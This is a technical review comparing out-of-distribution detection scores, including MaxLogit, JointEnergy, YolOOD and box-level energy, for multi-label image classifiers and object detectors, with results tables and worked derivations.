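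Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), repeats these results and adds a "typicality" score. For each label, he averaged the output probabilities of all known validation images in which that label's probability exceeded 50%. The average for "car", for example, is a template of what the classifier usually predicts alongside a car. The score measures how far an image's outputs are from the templates of its predicted labels.

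Hendrycks and colleagues treat unknown images as the positives. Their FPR95, where lower is still better, is therefore the share of known images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of unknown images.

| Score | VOC: AUROC | VOC: FPR95 | COCO: AUROC | COCO: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 90.9% | 35.6% | 90.3% | 40.4% |
| Typicality | 88.1% | 28.1% | 88.7% | 39.7% |
| LOF | 68.4% | 84.0% | 70.2% | 78.4% |
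| LogitAvg | 47.9% | 98.2% | 55.5% | 94.5% |
| Isolation forest | 46.3% | 98.6% | 41.4% | 95.6% |

MaxLogit has the highest AUROC on both datasets, but Typicality wrongly flags fewer known images at the 95% threshold, especially on VOC. Label co-occurrence therefore contains some information that the largest logit lacks. Typicality needs known images to build its templates, but not their labels.

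LogitAvg, the average of all the logits, separates known from unknown images hardly better than chance, probably because most labels are absent from any given image. At high temperature, the softmax version of ODIN subtracts this average from the largest logit, so it combines a very informative number with one that, at least by itself, contains almost no information.

Basart explains that the reported version of the isolation forest used only the largest logit, as MaxLogit does, and that using the full set of logits gave worse results. Even the reported version did worse than chance, probably because the method looks for unusual values in either direction. A photograph with an exceptionally clear car has an unusually high logit, so it looks like an outlier even though it clearly shows a known class. The same applies to LOF, which also worked best on the largest logit alone.

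To include MSP, Hendrycks and colleagues had to apply a softmax to the sigmoid classifier's outputs. On COCO, this caused a "19.6% drop in AUROC" compared with MaxLogit. They don't specify whether the drop is in percentage points, which would put MSP's AUROC at 71%, or relative, which would put it at 73%. Wang and colleagues later measured 72.4% for MSP and 90.9% for MaxLogit on COCO, using the same type of network and the same 20 unknown classes.

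MSP is therefore much worse than MaxLogit on multi-label images but still well above chance, ranking the known image higher in roughly seven of ten pairs. The example of the street and the skip, where MSP got the order badly wrong, shows how the error arises, but judging by the AUROC, most pairs are less extreme. Many photographs contain one dominant object, and an unknown image often produces several similar low logits instead of one that stands out.

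The experiment has some limits as evidence for MaxLogit. The unknown classes are quite unlike the known ones, and Basart notes that the unknown images are single-class ImageNet pictures, so one would expect all their logits to be low or zero. VOC and COCO photographs tend to show busier scenes, so the score may partly separate two styles of photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues also selected the unknown images by class, which means some may contain known objects. A picture of a croissant, for example, may also show a cup or a dining table, both of which are COCO classes. A high MaxLogit score would then be correct, but the test would count it as an error. Even with these favourable unknowns, a MaxLogit threshold that flagged 95% of them also flagged more than a third of the known images.

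### Similar classes weaken MSP too

Hendrycks and colleagues had another reason to replace MSP: it can be low when several classes are similar, even if each image has only one label. A classifier with hundreds of classes usually has several that look alike. If a photograph of a dog gives three similar breeds a logit of 9 each, MSP is about 0.33, even though nearly all the probability is on dog breeds. MaxLogit is 9, as it would be if only one breed had a high logit. The arithmetic is the same as for a photograph with three different objects, but here the three high logits are for alternative labels for the same object.

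In the single-label experiments, MaxLogit's advantage over MSP depends on the number and similarity of classes. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the two scores have almost the same average AUROC, 90.1% for MSP and 90.2% for MaxLogit. When the known data is Places365, which covers 365 types of scene, MaxLogit raises the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of this gain comes from artificial images, such as computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rises from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 other types of scene, AUROC rises only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 gets slightly worse.

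To test this explanation, Hendrycks and colleagues built a template for each class by averaging the softmax outputs of the validation images that the network assigned to it. They then scored each test image by the distance from its softmax output to the closest template. If the network usually splits its probability among three breeds for one kind of dog, a similar split no longer counts as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution. This method performed about as well as MaxLogit, which supports the idea that MSP is a poor score because ordinary confusion between classes lowers it just as unfamiliar images do.

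Similar classes probably account for part of MSP's deficit on COCO, where a van can resemble a car, a bus and a truck, but most of the deficit seems to come from applying a softmax to independent labels. The same paper reports that MaxLogit's average AUROC is 18 to 20 points above MSP's on COCO, but only two points above it on single-label ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, many of them similar. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use different unknown images.

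MaxLogit avoids the competition between labels by using only the highest logit. It therefore gives the same score of 4 to the photograph of a car and to the photograph of a car and a bus, although the second recognised object is further evidence that the image is familiar. Wang and colleagues' JointEnergy score uses this evidence by summing a separate energy for each label.

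## Combining the scores of several labels

JointEnergy starts from an energy score for each label. The label's sigmoid is a softmax over two logits, $f_i(x)$ for "present" and 0 for "absent", so its energy score is the logarithm of that softmax's denominator:

$$\log\left(e^0 + e^{f_i(x)}\right) = \log\left(1 + e^{f_i(x)}\right)$$

JointEnergy is the sum of these over all $K$ labels:

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{f_i(x)}\right)$$

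A label with a logit of 6 adds 6.002 to the sum, a label at 0 adds 0.69 and a label at −6 adds 0.002. A high logit therefore adds almost exactly its own value, while a strongly negative one adds almost nothing. In the earlier three-class example, the JointEnergy is 8.04 for the photograph of a car and a bus, 4.03 for the car alone and 0.05 for the skip.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two images that MaxLogit ranks in the wrong order. The known image, from VOC, shows a dog, a car, a chair and a person. It has a MaxLogit of 1.63 and a JointEnergy of 3.23. On the unknown image, from ImageNet, only the "bird" label has a high logit. Its MaxLogit is 2.14, higher than that of the known image, but its JointEnergy is lower, at 2.19.

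The figures for the bird image do not quite fit the formula, since a logit of 2.14 alone would contribute 2.25. The accompanying chart plots label-wise energies, so 1.63 and 2.14 are probably the largest energies rather than the largest logits. The two images rank in the same order either way. If so, the other labels add 1.60 to the known image's score and 0.05 to the unknown image's.

### Results on COCO, VOC and NUS-WIDE

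Wang and colleagues compared the scores on three DenseNet-121 networks, one for each dataset. They trained these networks in much the same way as Hendrycks and colleagues had trained their ResNet-101. The networks' mean average precision was 73.8% on COCO, 87.5% on VOC and 60.2% on NUS-WIDE.

For COCO and VOC, the unknown images came from the 20 ImageNet-22K classes that Hendrycks and colleagues picked for their MaxLogit experiment. NUS-WIDE has broad labels for animals, plants and flowers, so Wang and colleagues chose 20 other classes for it, such as battery, newspaper and paperclip. FPR95 is again the share of unknown images accepted as known.

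| Score | COCO: FPR95 | COCO: AUROC | VOC: FPR95 | VOC: AUROC | NUS-WIDE: FPR95 | NUS-WIDE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.9% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 60.8% |
| MaxLogit | 43.5% | 89.1% | 45.1% | 89.2% | 56.5% | 83.6% |
| ODIN (with sigmoids) | 43.5% | 89.1% | 45.1% | 89.2% | 56.5% | 83.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.9% | 88.6% | 41.7% | 88.7% | 62.7% | 84.0% |
| JointEnergy | 33.5% | 92.7% | 41.0% | 91.1% | 49.0% | 88.3% |

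The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the average vector of the closest class, allowing for how the features vary. It nearly matches JointEnergy's FPR95 on VOC but not on the other two datasets.

Replacing MSP with MaxLogit lowers FPR95 on COCO by 36 points, and replacing MaxLogit with JointEnergy lowers it by another 10, so most of the improvement comes from dropping the softmax. The gain from summing depends on the network. With a ResNet-101, JointEnergy improved on MaxLogit by only 3 points on COCO (31.5% against 34.5%), although it improved by about 4 points on VOC and 8 on NUS-WIDE. The tables don't include the original energy score computed on the same logits, which is an obvious competitor.

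The ODIN row almost repeats the MaxLogit row because the sigmoid version of ODIN differs from MaxLogit only in its pixel change. Wang and colleagues tuned this change on random noise and on distorted known images, such as averaged pairs and shuffled patches. *YolOOD* (Zolfi, Amit and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison on another network and reports that tuning selected a temperature of 1 and no pixel change, which reduces ODIN to MaxLogit.

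### What to add up

Unlike MaxLogit, JointEnergy converts the logits to energies and sums them. Wang and colleagues tested the conversion alone by taking the largest label-wise energy. The AUROC necessarily matched MaxLogit's on all three datasets, because $\log(1 + e^{f})$ always rises with $f$. The gain must therefore come from summing, but summing works only for some quantities. The table gives FPR95.

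| Score | COCO | VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 43.5% | 45.1% | 56.5% |
| Sum of all logits | 95.5% | 87.2% | 96.5% |
| Sum of all probabilities | 45.0% | 38.6% | 50.8% |
| JointEnergy, top 3 labels (COCO) or top 2 (VOC, NUS-WIDE) | 37.9% | 43.6% | 53.0% |
| JointEnergy, top 10 labels | 34.4% | 41.0% | 49.4% |
| JointEnergy, all labels | 33.5% | 41.0% | 49.0% |

The sum of all logits ranks images exactly as LogitAvg does, and it also fails because the absent labels dominate the total. A COCO photograph with three logits at 6 and 77 at −6 has a sum of −444, while an unknown image with all 80 logits at −3 has a sum of −240 and is scored as more familiar. The known photograph's score falls further as the logits of its absent labels become more negative.

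The sum of the sigmoid probabilities estimates how many known labels apply to the image. On VOC, its FPR95 is better than JointEnergy's (38.6% against 41.0%), but its AUROC is much worse (86.5% against 91.1%). A probability cannot exceed 1, so an image with one obvious object scores about 1, the same as an unknown image on which two labels each reach 0.5. JointEnergy separates these two cases because it keeps rising with the logit.

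The advantage of summed probabilities on VOC disappears with the ResNet-101, where JointEnergy has the lower FPR95 (32.0% against 36.0%). For COCO and VOC, the summed-logit results in the appendix are exactly the same whether the unknown images come from ImageNet or Textures, and so are the summed-probability results. At least one set of results is probably a copying error, so the comparison needs some caution.

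In the rows that sum over only the top labels, three labels are enough for more than half of JointEnergy's gain over MaxLogit on COCO. Going from ten labels to all 80 lowers FPR95 by only one more point.

### Does the sum measure a likelihood?

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for summing. They assume that the energy of a label gives the density of images that have this label:

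$$p(x \mid y_i = 1) = \frac{1 + e^{f_i(x)}}{Z_i}$$

Here $y_i = 1$ means that label $i$ is present, and $Z_i$ is a normalising constant. Taking logarithms and summing over the labels gives JointEnergy minus a constant. Bayes' rule then replaces each $p(x \mid y_i = 1)$ with $p(y_i = 1 \mid x)\,p(x) / p(y_i = 1)$. If the labels are independent once the image is given, the separate label probabilities multiply to a joint one:

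$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \log p(y_1 = 1, \ldots, y_K = 1 \mid x) + K \log p(x) + C$$

Wang and colleagues argue that both terms should be higher for known images because unknown images lie in regions of low density and have none of the labels.

They discuss the assumption that labels are independent, which they call sufficient but not necessary. This assumption is questionable when a vehicle could be a car or a bus but not both. But some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, because sigmoid outputs give only one probability per label.

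The joint probability is a bigger problem. Having several labels is evidence that an image is familiar, but the joint probability is the probability of having all $K$ labels at once, and no ordinary photograph contains all 80 COCO classes. For the earlier photograph with three logits at 6 and 77 at −6, the logarithm of the joint probability is about −462, compared with −244 for the unknown image whose logits are all −3. This term therefore ranks the unknown image far above the known one, much as the sum of raw logits does.

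The starting assumption also mixes up two densities. In the two-outcome model, $e^{f_i}$ belongs to "present" and $e^0 = 1$ to "absent". The density of images with the label should therefore be proportional to $e^{f_i}$, while $1 + e^{f_i}$, the total over both outcomes, should be proportional to $p(x)$, the density of all images. If $1 + e^{f_i}$ did stand for $p(x \mid y_i = 1)$, dividing by the sigmoid probability would give

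$$p(x) \propto \frac{(1 + e^{f_i(x)})^2}{e^{f_i(x)}} = e^{f_i(x)} + 2 + e^{-f_i(x)}$$

This expression has the same value for logits of 6 and −6, so an image that certainly contains a car and one that certainly doesn't would be treated as equally typical of the training data.

Reading $1 + e^{f_i}$ as proportional to $p(x)$ fixes this step and removes the odd joint probability, since JointEnergy becomes $K \log p(x)$ plus a constant, but each label then implies a different $p(x)$, when there should be only one. On the photograph of a car and a bus, $1 + e^{f_i}$ is about 56 for the car label and 1.01 for the horse label. On a photograph of a horse, the horse label would have the larger value, so no choice of normalising constants can make the two labels give the same $p(x)$ on both images.

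A simpler interpretation needs no density at all. The probability that label $i$ is absent is $1 - p_i = 1/(1 + e^{f_i})$, so each label-wise energy is $-\log(1 - p_i)$, and

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - p_i(x))$$

The product of 1 − p over all labels, where p is a label's sigmoid probability, equals exp(−JointEnergy). If the labels are independent given the image, this product is the probability that the image contains none of them. Thresholding JointEnergy then means accepting an image when the classifier gives a high enough probability that at least one known label is present, which matches Wang and colleagues' definition of an in-distribution image. For the two images in their example, JointEnergy values of 3.23 and 2.19 correspond to probabilities of 4% and 11% that no known label is present. The same product cancels when a softmax is applied to sigmoid logits.

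*Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a theoretical analysis by Zhang and Taneva-Popova (2023) also found that JointEnergy assumes independent labels and is the optimal probabilistic approach. So despite its name, the score does not use the relations between labels. If the logits are equal, a zebra and a toaster in the same photograph raise the score as much as a fork and a plate.

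### Many weak labels against one clear label

Independence matters most when many labels respond weakly. Suppose a classifier with 80 labels gives every label a logit of −2 on a blurred unknown image, while on a known image it gives one label a logit of 6 and the other 79 a logit of −6.

| Image | MaxLogit | Energy | JointEnergy | JointEnergy, top 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown: 80 labels at −2 | −2 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
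| Known: one label at 6, 79 at −6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

JointEnergy ranks the unknown image first, although none of its labels has a probability above 12%. If the 80 labels were independent, a 12% chance for each would make it almost certain that at least one is present. But if the blur raises all 80 logits together, JointEnergy counts the same weak evidence 80 times. The original energy score avoids this error because it stays close to the largest logit.

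Whether JointEnergy ranks the two images correctly depends on the number of labels. With VOC's 20 labels, the same logits correctly give the unknown image a lower score (2.5) than the known one (6.0). With 80 labels, even a network that ignored the image would get a considerable score. If it gave every label a probability of 3/80, an average of three labels per image, JointEnergy would be 3.1, about as much as a single label with a probability of 95% contributes.

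The example is artificial, and the weak labels did no harm on average on Wang and colleagues' unknown images, where FPR95 was slightly better with all 80 labels than with ten. Milder versions do occur, however. *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning* (Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva, 2025) shows unknown ImageNet pictures that JointEnergy accepted as known when applied to a COCO classifier. Most of them activated more than one label, even though each picture belonged to a single class. Aguilar and colleagues suggest that this happens because the animals look alike or the pictures share backgrounds such as sky, grass and sea.

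Limiting the sum to the top five labels would prevent the error in the table, but it raised FPR95 on COCO by about two points in Wang and colleagues' test. Aguilar and colleagues summarise another approach, from *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via exploiting sparsity and co-occurrence of labels* (2022), which discards low-confidence labels and weights the rest by how often they occur together. This addresses both the weak labels and the independence assumption.

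### Rare labels and the choice of training loss

JointEnergy can also reject images of known classes. A classifier sees few training examples of a rare class and tends to give it a lower logit, even when the prediction is correct. In *EDGE*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024) ordered the known classes by frequency and gradually removed images containing the most frequent classes. FPR95 and AUROC got worse on the remaining images. A good average can therefore hide poor results on images that show only rare classes.

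A training loss designed for unbalanced classes, the obvious remedy, made the problem much worse. Sun and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 classifiers on COCO with four losses and used Textures as the unknown images.

| Training loss | Mean average precision | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 74.3% | 33.8% | 95.6% |
| Asymmetric loss | 74.5% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| Focal loss | 72.5% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
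| Distribution-balanced loss | 74.1% | 100.0% | 50.1% |

The classifiers recognise the known classes about equally well but differ greatly at detecting unknown images. A likely reason, at least for focal and asymmetric loss, is that these losses give little weight to labels the network already rejects. Training then does less to push those logits from −2 to −6, and the small contributions of many such labels can add up in the score. The ranking was similar on VOC, where FPR95 was 4.5% with binary cross-entropy and 32% with focal loss. Accuracy on known classes evidently doesn't show whether a classifier's logits are suitable for JointEnergy.

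EDGE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, keeps binary cross-entropy and adds a collection of unknown training images. One extra term in the loss teaches the network to reject every label on these images. Another compares each unknown image with the $k$ known images that have the lowest JointEnergy, which are often those with rare labels:

$$\max\left(0,\; S_{\text{joint}}(x_{\text{unknown}}) - \bar{S}_{\text{lowest } k} + m\right)$$

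The penalty is zero only when the unknown image scores at least a margin $m$ below the average score of these difficult known images. Sun and colleagues report more even results across frequent and rare classes, but the method needs suitable unknown images for training.

### Changing the network and keeping the sum

Mei and colleagues kept the JointEnergy formula but constrained the network with spectral normalisation. This technique divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how much the layer can stretch distances between inputs. In a network with residual connections, it also helps keep different inputs apart, so an unknown image is less likely to get the features of a known one.

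Mei and colleagues report that FPR95 fell from 32.0% to 28.5% on VOC, with a ResNet-101 and the usual 20 unknown classes. On Textures it fell from 10.9% to 5.0%, which they describe as a 54% reduction. However, the baseline figures are the same as those Wang and colleagues had published for their own network. When Mei and colleagues trained their network without spectral normalisation, FPR95 on Textures was already 6.2%, so normalisation accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The result also depends on how many layers are normalised. With seven layers instead of nine, FPR95 on the ImageNet classes rose to 48.2%.

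### Evidence for and against a label

A sigmoid probability of 0.5 can mean that the image gives strong but conflicting signs of a car or that it gives hardly any sign either way. Aguilar and colleagues' evidential network separates the two by producing two logits per label, $f_i^p$ for positive evidence and $f_i^n$ for negative evidence. It converts them into the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of the label's probability is:

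$$\alpha_i = \text{ELU}(f_i^p) + 2, \qquad \beta_i = \text{ELU}(f_i^n) + 2, \qquad p_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range from −1 to 0, so both parameters stay above 1. The predicted probability is 0.5 whether $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are both 2 or both 20, but the distribution is narrower at 20 because there is much more evidence on each side.

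Total evidence alone is not a useful OOD score, since a firmly rejected label has plenty of it too. Aguilar and colleagues instead average two quantities, here with equal weights:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{K}{\sum_i \alpha_i} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta_i}\right)$$

An image with a higher $U$ is more likely to be unknown. The first part of $U$ falls as positive evidence accumulates, and the second rises with negative evidence. On one unknown image, the network produced both positive and negative evidence for the same four COCO classes. On known images, labels with strong positive evidence had almost no negative evidence.

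Aguilar and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 of this kind five times on each dataset and averaged the results. The table gives FPR95.

| Score | VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 48.3% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
| JointEnergy | 41.8% | 38.8% | 46.3% |
| Positive evidence only, summed | 41.7% | 38.8% | 46.3% |
| Positive and negative evidence, summed | 40.3% | 37.2% | 46.2% |

The positive evidence alone performs almost exactly like JointEnergy because ELU plus a constant has nearly the same shape as $\log(1 + e^f)$. Both are close to $e^f$ for strongly negative logits and grow linearly for large positive ones. The negative evidence is new, and adding it lowers FPR95 by about 1.5 points on VOC and COCO but hardly at all on NUS-WIDE.

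All the scores in this comparison come from the evidential network, and MaxLogit and JointEnergy use its positive logits. Wang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-101 with JointEnergy had an FPR95 of 32.0% on VOC and 31.5% on COCO, better than the evidential score on both. Training details differ, so this does not prove that evidential training does harm, but there is also no evidence that it beats an ordinary classifier with JointEnergy on these two datasets.

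### Comparing images with words

Liu, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *CMOOD*, avoid training a classifier altogether. They use CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space, so that the similarity of an image to a word can serve as a score. For each known class, GPT-4 generates related "positive concepts", such as typical features and objects often found nearby. The method also selects "negative concepts", words from a dictionary that are unlike any known class. The score combines three average similarities $\mu_k$, each over the $k$ best-matching entries in a list:

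$$S(x) = \left[\mu_k(\text{labels}) - \mu_k(\text{positive})\right] + \left[\mu_k(\text{labels}) - \mu_k(\text{negative})\right]$$

An image of an okapi might match the features of a giraffe better than it matches the word "giraffe", which lowers the first bracket. An image unrelated to any known class should match the negative concepts relatively well, which lowers the second. Averaging over the best $k$ matches is a compromise between using only the strongest label and using all labels, and it prevents many weak matches from dominating. The reported AUROC averages about 95% on both VOC and COCO, higher than JointEnergy's 91 to 93% in Wang and colleagues' tests. But CLIP learned from a vast range of images and text, so the difference cannot be credited to the scoring formula alone.

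### YolOOD learns from the rest of the picture

A training photograph contains more than its labelled objects, and a multi-label classifier makes little use of the rest. The label "car" on a street scene does not show which pixels belong to the car and which to a moose next to it. Zolfi and colleagues' YolOOD adds this information by turning a YOLOv5 detector into a multi-label classifier.

YolOOD divides the image into three grids of different resolutions. Each cell predicts an objectness score and a score for every known class, but no bounding box. In training, cells near the centre of a labelled object have an objectness target of 1, and all other cells have a target of 0. The model therefore learns to give road, sky and unlabelled objects low objectness scores without a separate collection of unknown images.

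To score a new image, YolOOD multiplies each cell's objectness by its class probabilities. If a cell covering a moose has a "horse" probability of 0.9 but an objectness of only 0.1, the product is 0.09. For each class, YolOOD takes the highest product in each of the three grids and adds them. The OOD score is the highest of these class totals.

Zolfi and colleagues compared YolOOD with an ordinary multi-label classifier of the same size, built on the same pre-trained YOLOv5 backbone. They also used unknown images from NUS-WIDE and Objects365, a large object-detection dataset, because these images often contain several objects and are harder than the usual ImageNet classes. They added 20 frequent Objects365 classes as another set of known data. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over five training runs, with Objects365 images as the unknowns.

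| Score | VOC | COCO | Objects365 (20 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.8% | 46.3% | 65.2% |
| MaxLogit | 28.9% | 16.4% | 30.0% |
| JointEnergy | 27.9% | 14.8% | 23.1% |
| YolOOD, automatic boxes | 18.4% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| YolOOD, original boxes | 16.4% | 11.5% | 17.2% |

The automatic boxes come from Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects named in a text prompt, so YolOOD can work with datasets that have only image labels. YolOOD's advantage over JointEnergy is mostly in FPR95. On the 20 Objects365 classes, YolOOD with the original boxes had an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 95.8% for JointEnergy. With VOC as the known data and NUS-WIDE images as the unknowns, YolOOD with the automatic boxes had a slightly worse FPR95 than JointEnergy, 21.2% compared with 20.2%.

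YolOOD also learns where objects are, unlike the ordinary classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. Zolfi and colleagues tested the rule separately by summing YolOOD's class scores instead of taking the highest. This raised FPR95 on COCO from 8.0% to 39.5%, averaged over both sets of unknown images. The class scores are products of probabilities, and the sum of 80 small products can exceed one large one.

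Summing worked much better with energies. Applying a version of JointEnergy to YolOOD's outputs lowered FPR95 on COCO from 11.5% to 7.1% with Objects365 images as the unknowns, although on VOC the result was about one point worse than with YolOOD's own score. The choice between combining all labels and using only the strongest therefore depends on how much the network and the formula suppress weak responses.

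## Scoring each detected box instead of the whole image

A multi-label classifier gives one out-of-distribution score per image, no matter how it combines its labels. Accepting the three parked cars in the street photograph while rejecting the moose beside them requires more than one score.

Scores of this kind will usually accept the image, because the cars alone produce a high logit. Suppose the street without the moose has logits of 5 for car, −4 for bus and −5 for horse, and the moose raises the horse logit to 1. MaxLogit stays at 5, while JointEnergy rises from 5.03 to 6.34 and energy from 5.00 to 5.02, which makes the image look more familiar. MSP falls from 1.00 to 0.98, but a real horse with a logit of 5 would have lowered it further, to 0.50.

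*VOS* (Du et al., 2022) therefore computes the score for each box. In its opening example, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K driving scenes labels a moose as a known class with high confidence. The score depends on the image $x$ and a predicted box $b$. An image classifier is the special case in which the box covers the entire image.

### Object-level energy and the background class

Each box has its own logits $f_k(x,b)$, so the energy formula carries over directly. Du and colleagues define the energy of a box with a weight $w_k$ for each class. With the sign flipped, so that higher means more likely known, the score is

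$$S_{\text{energy}}(x,b) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, e^{f_k(x,b)}$$

The training method learns the weights, which compensate for some classes having many more training boxes than others. An ordinary detector has no such weights, which is equivalent to setting them all to 1, so the formula is the same as for images.

The sum covers the $K$ known classes and leaves out the background class, which image classifiers do not have. For MSP, the paper doesn't specify how background enters. The usual confidence of a Faster R-CNN box keeps background in the denominator but takes the maximum over the known classes only:

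$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x,b) = \max_{i \le K} \frac{e^{f_i(x,b)}}{e^{f_{\text{bg}}(x,b)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x,b)}}$$

The treatment of background can change the ranking. The table shows three boxes from a detector with the classes car, bus and horse.

| Box | Logits (car, bus, horse, background) | MSP, known classes only | MSP, background in denominator | Energy, known classes only | Energy, background included |
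|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7, 2, −1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 7.01 |
| Moose taken for a horse | −1, −2, 4, 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 4.01 | 4.14 |
| Moose taken for background | −1, −2, 1, 5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 1.17 | 5.02 |

A softmax over the known classes alone cannot separate the car from the moose that looks like a horse. With background in the denominator, MSP equals the known-only value multiplied by $1 - p_{\text{bg}}$, so the score falls as the probability that the box contains no known object rises. The energy sum must exclude background, because otherwise a box that the detector classifies as empty road would get a high energy score and look familiar, as in the last row.

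Energy and the background probability are closely related. Dividing the probability of all known classes together by that of background gives

$$\frac{1 - p_{\text{bg}}}{p_{\text{bg}}} = e^{S_{\text{energy}} - f_{\text{bg}}}$$

The energy score is therefore the log-odds of a known class against background, plus the background logit. The log-odds depend only on the softmax output, but the background logit depends on the overall level of the logits. Softmax training doesn't control that level, just as it doesn't in single-label classifiers.

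Du and colleagues used only one of ODIN's two steps on a detector. They set the temperature to 1,000, as in the original work, but did not perturb the input pixels, because Faster R-CNN crops regions out of its features and they did not consider it differentiable end to end. Their ODIN score is therefore just a softmax score at high temperature.

### What a softmax box and a sigmoid box do with a moose

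Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, were the first to formalise detection with unknown objects as a separate problem. They sort detectors by how their classifiers reject regions without a known object. Early systems such as OverFeat had no background class, so they assigned every region to a known class. This caused so many false detections that researchers abandoned the design.

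Faster R-CNN and SSD, an early single-pass detector, use a softmax that includes a background class. If moose is not a known class, the softmax must divide the probability for a box on a moose among the known classes and background. Dhamija and colleagues point out that these detectors ignore the background probability when they pick a label, because it is often higher than that of the correct class even on known objects. With a detection threshold of 0.3, a box with 0.55 for background and 0.40 for horse is still reported as a horse.

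A detector with one sigmoid per class, such as the single-pass detector RetinaNet, can give an unknown object like a moose a low probability for every class. Dhamija and colleagues attribute this design to regions that contain several objects, such as a person on a chair with a cat on their lap, where several classes should have a probability near 1. But training doesn't force the probabilities to be low for inputs far from the training data. Each sigmoid learns a boundary between its class and the negatives in the training data, and an unknown object can fall on the positive side of that boundary, sometimes far enough from it to get a high probability.

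When a detector scores each class independently, a box can also have several correct labels, such as "woman" and "person", as in multi-label classification. A softmax would penalise that box, but MaxLogit would not. However, if the detector uses the highest class sigmoid as the box's confidence, MaxLogit ranks boxes in the same order as that confidence and adds no information.

Summing over labels is harder to justify for a box than for an image. High logits for "car" and "bus" often mean that a photograph contains both, but in a tight box around a single object they often mean that the detector is unsure which one the object is. Suppose a moose gets logits of 1 for horse, 1 for cow and 0 for sheep, while a real horse gets 3 for horse and strongly negative logits for the rest. JointEnergy is 3.32 for the moose and 3.05 for the horse, so the detector's confusion between three labels makes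 the moose look more familiar than the horse.

YOLO detectors with a separate objectness output could in principle catch such cases, since that output estimates whether the box contains a known object. But Dhamija and colleagues report that it is also high for many unknown objects, and they consider it a measure of generic objectness. A high value would then show that the box contains an object, but not whether the object belongs to a known class.

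### Confident mistakes

The scores work on boxes only if a detector is less confident about unknown objects than about known ones, and there are many counterexamples. Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained on the 20 VOC classes on pictures of elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which are VOC classes. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77. In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021), by Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN labelled sheep as cows and horses with confidences between 0.90 and 0.98. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) shows a VOC-trained Faster R-CNN confidently labelling a zebra as a horse.

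These hand-picked examples show that a detector can give an unknown object with a familiar shape the same confidence it would give a clear photograph of a known object. They don't show how often such errors happen. Any confidence threshold high enough to remove the "cow" at 0.96 would also remove all real cows below 0.96.

Part of the problem is that the last layer of the network discards some of the information in a box's features. If $v$ is perpendicular to the weight vectors of all classes, boxes with feature vectors $h$ and $h + v$ get the same logits. *FEVER-OOD* (2025) points out that a known and an unknown object can therefore have clearly different features but identical energy scores. The same applies to MSP, ODIN and every other score computed only from logits. The VOC detector in the benchmark of Du and colleagues has 1,024 features per box before the classification layer and at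 most 21 outputs, including background, so the features can vary in at least 1,003 independent directions without changing the logits.

### Only surviving boxes get a score

Only a detector's final boxes get an OOD score, so the score misses any unknown object that earlier filtering removes. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2024) points out that an unknown object without a confident region proposal never reaches the classifier. It therefore has no class logits, and no change to the OOD score can recover it. After the proposal stage, the detection threshold and NMS remove more boxes.

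The detection threshold keeps only boxes with high enough confidence in a known class. If a detector correctly gives a moose low probabilities for all known classes, the threshold removes its box before OOD scoring. The OOD score is therefore computed only for moose that the detector has already misclassified as a known class.

Suppose a detector processes 100 photographs of moose. The highest known-class probability is below 0.5 in 80 of them, between 0.5 and 0.9 in 12, and above 0.9 in 8. If every moose received a score, a cut-off at 0.9 would accept 8% of them as known. With a detection threshold of 0.5, only 20 boxes remain, and the same detector with the same score and cut-off accepts 8 of them, or 40%.

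This selection weakens MSP the most. If MSP keeps background in the denominator, it is the same score that the detector has already thresholded, so rejecting boxes with an MSP below 0.9 leaves the same boxes as raising the detection threshold to 0.9. Energy can still add information, because it depends on the overall level of the logits and the thresholded score does not.

There is little direct evidence of how large the selection effect is in these experiments. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the number of ignored unknown objects can depend largely on the confidence and NMS thresholds, but they report only relative changes. On BDD100K, training with artificial outliers raised the number of boxes on unknown data by 25% compared with an ordinary Faster R-CNN, so the two detectors' FPR95 values are calculated from different sets of boxes.

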